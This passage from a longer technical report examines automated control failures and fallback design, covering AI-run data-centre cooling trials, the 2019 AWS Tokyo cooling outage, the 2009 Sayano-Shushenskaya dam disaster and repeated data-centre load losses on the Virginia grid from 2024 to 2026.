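The networks can all make the same wrong prediction. Early versions ignored the settings almost completely, because the old controller had rarely varied many of them and the networks could predict its results well from other readings. Ten such networks could easily all have predicted that a harmful change would make no difference. Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks on relationships that cooling engineers already knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low.

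The limits also caused trouble. Managers at the two sites could usually recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to express every limit as a formula. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so at times no combination of settings satisfied them all. (One limit might require two pumps to run while another caps the flow below what two pumps deliver.) Others ruled out settings that the old controller had been using. The engineers had to find these problems one by one and relax the limits with Trane's help.

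When the AI found no permitted settings, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the building reverted to its rule-based controller. DeepMind, Google and Trane staff could also stop the AI by hand if its choices worried them. After a manual stop, the AI could resume only when Trane flipped a switch at the site.

The sensor inside one chiller read about 1 °C too high, so a setpoint of 7.2 °C produced water at roughly 6 °C. The program learned to use a setpoint of 8.3 °C, which saved energy and kept the water just within its 7.2 °C limit. This could easily have worried an operator who didn't know about the faulty sensor, because the setpoint would look like a violation on a screen. If a technician corrected the sensor, the same setpoint would at first make the water too warm.

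The trials also put the fallback into regular use, although that wasn't their purpose. To compare the two controllers fairly, the team alternated them daily at each site, so the rule-based controller took over every second day for three months.

### AI cooling in 2026

Google's savings figures are old. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the claim is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other companies could save.

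It is unclear whether Google still uses the 2018 system. Google's web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the company's average power usage effectiveness for 2025 as 1.09, meaning that cooling and everything else added 9% to the energy used by the computers. The page doesn't mention AI-run cooling. Neither do the passages on efficiency and cooling in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), although Google had good reason to advertise it there.

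Other companies do report current use. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes adaptive AI controls at several of its data centres. The controls at one Frankfurt site save 900 megawatt-hours a year, or about 100 kilowatts on average, and the company is considering a wider rollout. However, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with neural networks as still at an early stage in full-scale data centres.

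Newer systems may also leave people less time to step in. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 post, now leads Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for data centres. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* advertises a controller for the liquid that cools AI chips and reports production tests at NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital. The company claims that the controller responds in seconds instead of minutes when the chips' workload jumps, and that it cuts temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. Operators had minutes to question a decision by Google's system, but they could not review this controller's decisions before they took effect, so protection would have to come from fixed limits and an automatic fallback.

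### Tokyo, 23 August 2019

Google's fallback relied on a working control system in the data centre. That kind of system failed at a Tokyo data centre where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out servers. The fullest account, Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019), describes conventional control software and mentions no AI.

The control system ran on several computers so that it could keep running if one failed. It sent commands to fans and chillers, either directly or through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that control equipment in many plants. Shortly before the accident, the system began a failover, switching from one of its computers to another. During a failover, it exchanges messages with the cooling equipment and sensors so that the replacement computer has current information. This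 time, a bug in another company's code produced far too many of these messages, and the control system stopped responding.

Amazon had designed the cooling equipment to run at maximum if the control system failed, until the system came back. That wastes electricity, but nobody has to diagnose anything first. Most of the data centre did switch to maximum, but the cooling shut down in a small part of it. The operators then tried "purge" mode, which bypasses the central control system and quickly blows the hot air out, but that also failed in the affected areas.

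The operators also relied on the control system to monitor the cooling plant, and without it they had what Amazon calls "minimum visibility". They had to inspect and reset all the affected equipment by hand and set it to maximum cooling. While doing this, they found that some of the PLCs controlling the air handlers had frozen too, which was why both maximum cooling and purge mode had failed. The temperature began to fall once staff had reset those PLCs.

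TechWave (2019), a Japanese technology news site, recorded Amazon's public notices during the afternoon. The table combines them with the times in Amazon's summary.

| Japan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:36 | Overheated servers begin to shut down |
| 13:18 | Amazon tells customers that it is investigating connection problems |
| 13:47 | Amazon confirms that some servers are impaired |
| 14:27 | Amazon announces that it has found the root cause |
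| 15:21 | Staff have restored the affected cooling systems |
| 18:30 | The vast majority of affected servers and storage volumes are working again |

Restoring the cooling took two hours and 45 minutes from the first shutdowns, including 54 minutes after Amazon announced that it had found the cause. Amazon does not say when the control system froze, so outsiders cannot tell how much warning the operators had before servers began to fail. Shutting down probably saved most of the servers, but Amazon had to retire some damaged hardware.

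Afterwards, Amazon disabled the type of failover that had triggered the bug and trained its local staff to recognise and fix the problem. It also began changing the air handlers so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs, as it already did in the company's newest designs. Amazon was confident that its staff could now reset the system before customers noticed anything.

A control-system failure disabled AWS air handlers again in June 2021, this time in Frankfurt, according to Amazon's explanation quoted in Proficloud's *AWS Outage June 10 2021* (2021). Proficloud, a cloud service for industrial controllers, ran partly on the affected servers. It warned customers that a separate fault in their controllers' software might prevent some from reconnecting after the outage until they were rebooted, so the cooling failure could create work for technicians at industrial sites elsewhere.

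### The October 2025 outage

An AWS outage in October 2025 shows how redundant automatic processes can interfere with each other, although it involved software and not physical plant. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program planned the address records used to find DynamoDB, a widely used database service. For reliability, three independent copies of a second program installed those plans. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy installed a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the other copy's clean-up then deleted. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, this left the service's main address record in the company's Northern Virginia region empty. It also left the system in an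 inconsistent state that stopped all three copies from installing another plan, so people had to repair it. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records by 02:25, after repairing some of their internal tools. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had built up more work than it could clear. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and customers could not start new servers normally until 13:50. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

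### What makes an override real

An override is useful only if it still works after the failure it is meant for. To check this, engineers can trace the command from the operator's button to the fan or valve and note every component it depends on. In Tokyo, purge mode did not need the central control system, but it did need the PLCs. Maximum cooling needed them too, so one fault could disable both.

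Two safeguards that share a component can be much less reliable than they look. Suppose each of two emergency modes fails in one emergency in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both should then fail together in only one in 10,000. But if both also depend on a PLC that freezes in one emergency in 200, they will fail together about fifty times as often.

Google's option to leave AI control protects the plant against a bad decision by the AI or a lost connection to the cloud, because the conventional rules run on site. If the on-site control system froze, as Amazon's did, switching off the AI would not help. In the Tokyo data centre, an AI optimiser and any attempt to override it would both have depended on the same PLCs.

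Operators also need to be able to monitor the plant without relying on the failed system. A separately wired display with a few temperature readings and running lights might have shown the Tokyo team which air handlers had stopped and where to go first. Amazon's listed remedies include a better purge mode and more training, but no such display.

Regular use keeps a fallback working and shows people what it does. The alternating days in the 2022 trials gave the rule-based controller this regular use. Some common tests don't include a takeover. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing learned cooling control in stages, including a "shadow mode" in which the existing system stays in charge and the AI's decisions are only logged. This tests the AI's judgement, but the AI never has control to give up.

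Drills also have to resemble real failures. If Amazon's staff had practised by shutting the central control system down cleanly, the PLCs might well have gone to maximum cooling as designed, and staff would have concluded that the fallback worked. In the accident, however, the control system flooded its devices with messages before it stopped, and some PLCs froze. A more useful drill would also freeze some PLCs, in one server room at a time, and have staff restore cooling without their usual screens.

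## The Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in 2009: a fire at one power station and a disaster at another

On the evening of 16 August 2009, a fire at the Bratsk hydroelectric station in Siberia cut its communication lines to the regional grid control centre. The grid's operators, called dispatchers, had been using Bratsk to balance supply and demand, so they gave the job to Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia's largest hydroelectric station, hundreds of miles away (Claims Journal, 2009). This worked as a fallback for the grid, but at 08:13 the next morning a turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya broke loose, water flooded the turbine hall, and 75 people died. The automatic controllers involved were conventional and contained no AI.

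Rostekhnadzor, the Russian industrial safety regulator, published its report on 3 October 2009 but withdrew it a few months later, according to *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* (Hamill, 2020). Much of its content is still available in summaries, including *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009), a set of slides for insurance engineers.

### How stations share frequency regulation

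All the large generators on a grid spin in step, and in Russia their normal speed corresponds to a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When customers use more power than the stations produce, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down. Suppose generators totalling 30,000 megawatts (MW) are running and there is a sudden shortage of 300 MW. With rotors of typical weight, the frequency falls by about 0.06 Hz in the first second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49.5 Hz after about eight seconds. Protective equipment starts to disconnect parts of the grid at roughly that frequency, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), which summarises a talk by the turbine engineer Don Erpenbeck.

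The governor responds first. It is a controller on each turbine that measures the turbine's speed and moves the wicket gates, the vanes that let water in. *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021) describes a governor that ignores very small deviations and corrects larger ones in proportion. Like the simple rule for the heated tank, this leaves a small error. In what engineers call secondary regulation, a slower program at the control centre removes that error by changing the power setpoints of a few chosen stations.

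Hydroelectric stations suit this work because they can change their output quickly. If several share it, each has to adjust less, and the grid has a reserve if one drops out. Bratsk normally did 80% of the region's regulation and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%, according to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the regulator's findings. If demand fell by 500 MW, Sayano-Shushenskaya would normally have had to cut its output by 100 MW, but after the fire it would have had to cut the full 500 MW.

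### The night of 16 August

Sayano-Shushenskaya had ten units, each rated at 640 MW and made up of a turbine and generator on one shaft. At that night's water level, a unit ran acceptably but inefficiently below about 265 MW, and well between about 570 and 640 MW. Between those two ranges, in what engineers called zone II, the flow became unstable and shook the machine. Erpenbeck compares passing through such a zone to an earthquake and says that companies try to do it quickly and rarely.

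Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* has the best timeline. A fire alarm went off at Bratsk at 20:31 local time, and the fire cut the main and backup lines. The dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over, and staff there switched the plant's joint controller to regulating mode. From then on, the program at the control centre set the plant's total output, the joint controller divided it among the units, and the governors moved the gates.

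At 23:14 the dispatchers started unit 2, which had been in reserve, and put it on regulation as well. It became the priority unit, the first to change its output when the total changed. The dispatchers considered it the most reliable because the plant had repaired it between January and March. But the repair had not fixed its vibration. Kolesnikov puts the vibration afterwards at 93% of the permitted limit, when a properly repaired unit should have been at 38%. Power Magazine reports that the plant had taken unit 2 out of service in early August because it was vibrating too much.

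According to Water Power Magazine, the station's output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW overnight, and unit 2 had the largest swings. *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (Федоров and Петреня, 2021), written by two members of the official commissions, reports that the unit passed through zone II five times and failed on the sixth. Its turbine bearing was vibrating by about 600 micrometres thirteen minutes before the accident and by 840 at the moment of failure, against a limit of 160. Vibration at the other units did not exceed about 200 micrometres.

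### What the controllers measured

It was not foolish to let one unit do most of the moving. Suppose six units are producing 600 MW each and the total must fall by 400 MW. If they share the reduction equally, each drops to 533 MW, and all six end up in zone II. If one unit drops to 200 MW instead, it crosses the zone and the other five keep running smoothly. The crossing can be short. Kolesnikov reports that unit 2 entered zone II 232 times in 2009 and spent 46 minutes there in all, an average of 12 seconds each time. (He still faults the joint controller's design for keeping units there too long.)

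This method puts most of the strain on the priority unit, so that unit needs to be in good condition. But the joint controller, which the plant had formally commissioned less than a month earlier, did not account for each unit's vibration or physical condition. The plant had no criteria for choosing the priority unit or deciding how long it should have priority, and the turbine's manufacturer had not approved the method.

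The dispatchers were no better informed. Their screens showed output, power flows, voltages and switch positions, according to the Russian grid operator's bulletin, *Подвиг диспетчера* (СО ЕЭС, 2011). From that information, unit 2 looked like a newly repaired machine that could supply up to 640 MW. The ordinary operating data contained one hint of a problem. Just before the accident, unit 1 was producing 570 MW with its gates 70% open, while unit 2 was producing only 475 MW with its gates 69% open, but such a gap can also appear briefly while a unit's output is changing.

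Operators at the plant were on the loop and could have stopped unit 2. Accounts of the plant's vibration monitoring differ. According to Power Magazine, a new vibration monitor was working, but the plant had not formally accepted it, so staff were not allowed to rely on it. Kolesnikov says it was out of service, and Erpenbeck says that operators turned off alarms that kept sounding. Power Magazine's and Erpenbeck's accounts are compatible, and readings survive from the last minutes, which suggests that some instrument was recording. In any case, Erpenbeck says vibration like this can be felt in a power station's car park. The plant had no vibration trip to shut the unit down automatically.

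An AI controller could easily have failed to account for vibration too. If engineers had trained it to follow the grid's demand and had left vibration out of its inputs and its reward, nothing would have led it to use unit 2 less. Adding vibration would have helped only if the training simulator had modeled realistically how wear builds up. An engineer could have read the conventional joint controller's rule for dividing the load and seen that it ignored vibration. A learned policy is harder to read, although an engineer could still see from its list of inputs that vibration was missing.

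### The flood and the recovery

Eighty steel studs, each 80 millimetres thick, held down the heavy steel cover on top of each turbine chamber. The bearing that carried the rotating parts rested on this cover, so their weight also helped to hold it down against the water pressure. When the studs on unit 2 broke, about 1,700 tonnes of machinery rose out of the pit, followed by water from the reservoir.

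Within 49 seconds every running unit was off the grid. Water short-circuited the electrical equipment, and the plant lost its lighting, its controls and the power to work its gates. Only unit 5's wicket gates closed automatically. The remaining way to stop the water was to lower the intake gates at the top of the dam. Engineering New Zealand mentions a control-room button for this, while Kolesnikov says there was none, but a button would not have worked without power. Unlike the steam valve on the heated tank, the intake gates did not close by themselves when the power failed.

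Staff climbed the dam in the dark, broke into a locked control room and lowered the gates by hand. They finished at 09:30 by most accounts and at 10:00 by Erpenbeck's. Closing the gates created a new danger, because the river was still filling the reservoir and the spillway gates had no power. Workers borrowed a generator and began to open the spillway gates at about 11:30. By Kolesnikov's estimate, the reservoir could otherwise have overflowed the dam within two days.

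About 300 people were at the plant that morning, although a normal shift was about 12. Sixty-five of the dead were maintenance contractors.

At first the dispatchers could not tell what had happened. They saw the station's output fall from 4,170 to 100 MW, and one of them suspected a fault in the telemetry, the automatic transmission of readings. After about a minute the telemetry failed. The display still showed a smaller station downstream generating power after it had stopped, and a substation as connected when an engineer there reported no voltage. The dispatchers learned what had happened when the plant's shift chief reached them by mobile phone.

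One minute after the accident, before they knew everything that had happened, they ordered Bratsk to raise its output from 2,300 to 3,200 MW. Bratsk could evidently take orders again by then, and according to Kolesnikov the interruption after the fire lasted only 30 minutes. It is unclear why Sayano-Shushenskaya was still doing all the regulation more than eleven hours after the fire. The equipment for automatic regulation may have taken longer to repair than the telephone line.

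Automatic protection had meanwhile disconnected 980 MW of industrial demand elsewhere in Siberia, and 1,000 MW flowed in from Kazakhstan. Two aluminium smelters near the dam had lost all their power, and the dispatchers had about six hours to restore it before the metal inside solidified. One smelter received its first 150 MW after an hour and a half. All customers had full supply again after 14 hours, but the power station was not fully rebuilt until the end of 2014.

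### Why the cover came off

According to JEPIC's summary of the official findings, regulating the grid required more of the station than it could handle, and the resulting pressure swings broke the studs, so the cover came off. In 2015 representatives of RusHydro, the company that owned the plant, blamed the studs' long exposure to high-frequency vibration. СО ЕЭС, whose dispatchers had moved the regulation to Sayano-Shushenskaya, stresses the vibration after the repair and the lack of working monitors. In December 2014 a court sentenced the plant's director and chief engineer to six years in prison each.

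The load changes alone cannot explain the failure, because unit 4 entered zone II 490 times in 2009, more than twice as often as unit 2, and its cover held. Of the 49 studs from unit 2 that investigators examined, 41 had fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time the load on the metal rises and falls. On average, the cracks covered about 65% of a stud's cross-section. Six studs had intact threads, which suggests that their nuts had come off or were never fitted.

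By a rough calculation, the damaged studs could hold only about a quarter more than the load on them. With the steel that Федоров and Петреня describe, a sound stud could hold about 230 tonnes, so 80 could hold about 18,000. Erpenbeck puts the upward force of the water at up to 6,500 tonnes. The weight of the machinery offset about 1,700 of that, leaving 4,800 for the studs, which began with almost four times the strength they needed. With six out of use and the rest cracked by 65%, they could hold about 6,000 tonnes. This assumes that the studs shared the load equally, which cracked studs don't do.

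Erpenbeck agrees that fatigue was the root cause, but thinks the studs were still strong enough that something must have triggered the final break. He suggests a surge of water pressure, a short circuit in the generator, or a sudden loss of load that pulled the rotor off centre. If the calculation is roughly right, the trigger did not have to be large, and another pass through zone II might have been enough.

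Hamill, a hydropower engineer, disagrees with the official account. He thinks that unit 2 suddenly lost its load and its governor closed the wicket gates so fast that the column of water below the turbine broke apart and slammed back up against the cover. This would also explain the similar damage to units 7 and 9, which he says neither the regulator nor the courts properly explained. However, Erpenbeck attributes that damage to short circuits, and Power Magazine's report that only unit 5's gates closed automatically is hard to reconcile with Hamill's theory. Hamill notes that the published record does not give how fast the governors could close the gates, a figure that would help to test his explanation.

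Researchers also disagree about what caused the vibration. *О механизме возникновения высокого уровня вибраций турбин Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (Курзин and Селезнев, 2010) traces it to pressure waves in the turbines' water passages that can become unstable. Kuznetsov and colleagues modelled the turbine, generator and governor together and found that their interaction could cause vibration, an effect that did not appear in simpler models. The model does not establish that this interaction caused the vibration at Sayano-Shushenskaya.

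The fire probably had more effect on when unit 2 failed than on whether it failed. Without the fire, the unit might well have stayed in reserve that night, but its studs were already badly cracked and the plant's staff were still willing to run it.

### Was the accident inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so failures can combine in sequences that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, with so little slack between steps that people have few chances to pause or improvise. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common. He distinguished them from component-failure accidents, in which a part breaks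 and the consequences follow a foreseeable path.

Sayano-Shushenskaya fits only part of this theory. The turbine hall was tightly coupled, since less than a minute passed between the first failure and the loss of the whole station. Some of the interactions were also complex. Few people would have expected a fire in a communications room at Bratsk to send a damaged turbine at another station through zone II. The flood then disabled the equipment that operators needed to stop it. The grid had more slack because it could draw on reserve power and imports and disconnect customers, and it recovered within a day.

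The central failure, however, was easy to understand. Unit 2's vibration had been above its limit for weeks, and a rule against running any unit above 160 micrometres would have kept it off that night. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions, and he accepted that most accidents are component failures. By his definitions, this was mainly a component-failure accident that spread through a tightly coupled plant, so it is poor evidence that such disasters are inevitable. It does not refute his theory either, and critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have complained that his categories are too loose to test.

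A later Russian disturbance fits Perrow's idea better. *Обзор аварий в Единой энергосистеме России, вызванных некорректной работой систем регулирования гидротурбин* (Герасимов and Гуриков, 2024) describes how conventional governors at two hydroelectric stations behaved on 1 August 2017. Poor settings at Zeya and an error in the control program at Bureya let the frequency swing between 45 and 53 Hz. Bureya's output fell from 1,500 MW to zero, and customers lost 1,200 MW. In simulations, correcting the governors at either station made the swings die down, so the failure depended on how the two stations' controllers behaved together.

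Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such systems. They need central command, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they are so complex that only people on the spot can work out what is happening, so they need local judgement too. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other high-reliability researchers replied that some organisations manage both. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company, and found that these organisations trained constantly, encouraged people to report mistakes and, in a crisis, let whoever knew most take charge, whatever their rank.

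Sayano-Shushenskaya lacked these habits. People at the plant knew that unit 2 shook, but they let the joint controller keep moving it through zone II. Hamill recommends that operators have the right to refuse an unsafe order, which is very close to what the high-reliability researchers observed. But those researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so their work shows that such habits are possible, not that every company can keep them up. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, an area that had seemed to be a success for the high-reliability view.

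Leveson and three colleagues criticised both schools in a 2009 paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that both confuse reliability with safety. The joint controller illustrates the difference, because it reliably supplied the power the grid needed but drove unit 2 through zone II to do so. Leveson also thinks Perrow is too pessimistic, since engineers can design systems with looser coupling and simpler interactions. She doubts that local judgement is enough, because people in one place may not see how their decisions affect another. If the plant's operators had stopped unit 2, for example, the dispatchers would have had to find its share of the regulation elsewhere.

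Under STAMP, her accident model, the plant needed a constraint that no unit runs while its vibration is above the limit, and a way to enforce it. The rebuilt station has both. Федоров and Петреня report that its protection system now includes vibration monitoring with three parallel channels, and that the new turbines vibrate much less and have a narrower zone II. The intake gates now close automatically, and the dam has emergency generators on top.

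Perrow also objected to remedies of this kind, arguing that safety devices add new interactions. A vibration trip protects the turbine by shutting it down, which can take as much as 640 MW off the grid without warning. Dispatchers can cover the loss of one unit from reserve, but if several units with the same settings tripped together, they could lose thousands of megawatts at once.

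## Virginia's data centres: thousands of megawatts leaving the grid at once, 2024 to 2026

After a short circuit on a single power line on 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW switched at once from the grid to their own backup power. A similar load left the grid in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW left on 22 July 2026. In 2024 and 2026 the line's protection and the data centres' backup equipment worked as designed, but grid operators had not foreseen how the two would interact. The equipment followed fixed rules and did not use AI, although some of the computing it protects is AI work.

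Dominion Energy owns the power lines in this area, and PJM Interconnection balances supply and demand across Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. According to Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data-centre business, the company serves the largest data-centre market in the world, where demand peaked at 4,000 MW in 2025. Most of these data centres are close together, so a fault on one line can disturb the voltage at many of them at once.

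### Six dips in 82 seconds

A short circuit on a power line, called a fault, lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the line. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning, for example, causes a flash across an insulator that dies out once the current stops. The breakers therefore close again after a short pause, which is called automatic reclosing, and the line often returns to service. If the cause is still there, the line short-circuits again, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. After a set number of attempts, they stay open.

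The best account of the 2024 event is *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. At about seven in the evening, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts voltage surges to the ground) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. The breakers at the two ends of the line each attempted to reclose three times. The first attempts were simultaneous and the others came at different times, so the grid went through six faults in all.

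| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arrester fails | 0.0 | 42 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose together | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | End A recloses a second time | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | End B recloses a second time | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | End A recloses a third time | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | End B recloses a third time | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Servers cannot tolerate that even briefly, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over at once. Most use batteries and return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Another type draws power from a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the servers back to the grid by hand.

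The data-centre owners told NERC's investigators that some sites also count voltage dips. If a site detects a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. This makes sense for the data centre, because repeated dips suggest that the supply is failing and the batteries last only long enough to start a generator.

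The third dip arrived 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW left with it and did not return for hours, although the voltage had been low for a total of only 0.17 seconds. (NERC's text calls this dip the third reclosing attempt, while its table lists it as the second attempt at one end. Both are right if the simultaneous first attempts count as two.)

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counting rule. Each scheme would have passed a test on its own, like the two tank controllers that became unstable only when both were on, but nobody had compared the breakers' timings with the data centres' counting rule. A small change to either could have prevented most of the loss. If the breakers had made their later attempts at 65, 70, 135 and 140 seconds, no minute would have contained three dips. That would have kept the line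 out of service longer whenever the first attempt failed but a later one would have succeeded. The data centres could also have raised their limit from three dips to seven.

No person approved any of these actions, and the grid's operators could not reconnect the data centres themselves, only deal with the effects. With less demand, the generators sped up, and the frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz before settling after about four minutes. The voltage also rose, to 7% above normal, because less power was flowing through the lines. To lower it, operators disconnected capacitor banks, which support the voltage when the lines are heavily loaded.

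In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, published in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Savalia designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a rack of servers losing power can cost it a great deal, so designers had good reason to make data centres disconnect from the grid early. When the industry was small, this hardly affected the grid.

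*NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that planning studies also failed to predict the many losses of computing load that NERC has analysed since 2022. PJM puts the loss on 17 February 2025 at about 1,500 MW. NERC's annual report, as summarised by Utility Dive, gives 1,800 MW for a loss that month, probably the same one. NERC counted two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

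### 22 July 2026

At 07:56 on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's findings, and Dominion added its own log. Protection equipment cleared every fault within two to three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

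According to the log, the breakers repeated the 2024 pattern almost to the second, with further attempts about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW eight seconds after the third dip. The timing fits a three-dip counter if the readings reached the log a few seconds late, but neither company has said that counters caused the loss. PJM attributes the loss more generally to poor ride-through, meaning the data centres did not stay connected through a brief disturbance.

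The sudden drop in demand pushed the voltage up. According to PJM, the high voltage made a second group of data centres, which were using another 1,099 MW, leave the grid. The data centres were now reacting to each other through changes in voltage, an effect the 2024 review does not describe.

PJM's and Dominion's figures differ slightly. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 MW, from 17,448 to 13,579, but Dominion's two recorded losses add up to 4,069 MW. Some of the load lost first may have returned before the second loss, or other customers may have used more.

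The times are harder to reconcile, because Dominion recorded the second loss at 07:57:40, more than a minute after the first, whereas PJM's readings show the whole drop by 07:56:45. If PJM's times are right, the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect within seconds. If Dominion's are right, the second group disconnected ten seconds after the final reclosing attempt, so the last voltage dips may also have contributed.

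PJM's operators had to remove a surplus of about 3,900 MW. They ordered power stations to produce less, and the imbalance was back within its limit after nine minutes (the standard allows 30). The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Protective equipment automatically disconnected capacitor banks, operators took further steps to lower the voltage, and nearby generators' voltage controls helped. The data centres' staff moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, much faster than in 2024.

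Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026 but does not appear to have published it. The analysis may not cover the data centres' settings, because Dominion promised it in its account of the broken line. Dominion also said in its preliminary findings that one data centre fed current back into the short circuit, but did not explain this.

### Common-mode response

Engineers call it a common-mode response when many devices do the same thing at the same moment because they share a design, a setting or a model. Suppose an area has 100 data centres that use 30 MW each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the grid during a fault. If they differ enough to act independently, a fault removes 300 MW on average. A loss of 600 MW or more happens about once in 500 faults, and all 3,000 MW practically never leave together. If they all have the same settings and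 see the same voltage, one fault in ten removes all 3,000 MW and the rest remove nothing.

The average loss is 300 MW in both cases, and each building disconnects from the grid as often in one case as in the other, so an owner with only one site's records could not tell which case applied. Grid planners would need the settings of many sites, which belong to competing companies.

According to Savalia, northern Virginia came to resemble the second case because companies copied standard designs, including the protective settings, from one campus to the next as the industry grew. Makers of wind and solar equipment had earlier created a similar problem. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, recalls that the inverters connecting wind and solar plants to the grid were also set to disconnect during minor disturbances. Adding more generators or data centres of the same kind increased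 the amount of supply or demand the grid could lose at once.

If thousands of megawatts of data centres all reconnected automatically as soon as the voltage recovered, the grid would face a sudden shortage just after a surplus. NERC's review therefore recommends that operators agree limits on how fast large customers reconnect. In 2024 the data centres reconnected slowly, by hand, which was inconvenient for them but easier for the grid.

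Identical learned controllers could also take many data centres off the grid at once, though the Virginia events are not evidence of this because they involved no learned controllers. Suppose a company used reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides when a data centre should leave the grid, then copied it to 100 sites. Neighbouring copies would measure almost the same voltage and apply the same policy, so they would tend to disconnect together. Training a separate controller for each site might not prevent this. If every training run used the same simulator and a reward that penalised lost servers but did not include the effect on the grid, each controller would probably learn to disconnect early.

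A learned policy would be harder for planners to read than a dip counter's settings, so they would have to test it with many different sequences of dips. They would have to repeat the tests after each update, which could change the behaviour of all 100 sites overnight.

### How close the grid came to trouble

The grid's operators did not lose control by the definition used here, because each time they kept the grid within safe limits, even though they had not expected the disturbance. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability in July 2026.

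By a crude estimate, between 16,000 and 21,000 MW of demand would have to leave the grid at once to raise the frequency by half a hertz, at least four times as much as left in July 2026. The estimate comes from dividing the megawatts lost by the rise above 60 Hz, which gives about 32,000 MW per hertz for 2024 and 41,000 for 2026. It assumes that the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz and that generators could keep reducing their output, but Savalia points out that those already running at their minimum cannot go lower. A similar loss on a mild night, when demand is low, could therefore be harder to handle than one on a July morning.

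Voltage is the more immediate worry because it is a local problem, and high voltage can disconnect data centres, which raises the voltage further. Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand in July 2026. If the high voltage caused the second loss, each megawatt disconnected in the first group led to the loss of about 0.37 MW more (1,099 ÷ 2,970). As long as this ratio stays below one, each group is smaller than the last and the losses eventually stop, but above one the groups would grow until few sensitive data centres remained connected. Similar feedback occurred in the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, although there power stations disconnected rather than data centres.

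The ratio depends on local conditions, such as how close the voltage already is to its upper limit and how quickly capacitors switch off. It could rise as more data centres are built in the same area. Two events are too few to establish a trend in the ratio, but the amount of power lost has more than doubled since 2024.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these losses happen in seconds and leave operators "little or no room for real-time responses". Prevention therefore depends on the settings that companies choose in advance.

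### New requirements for large computing loads

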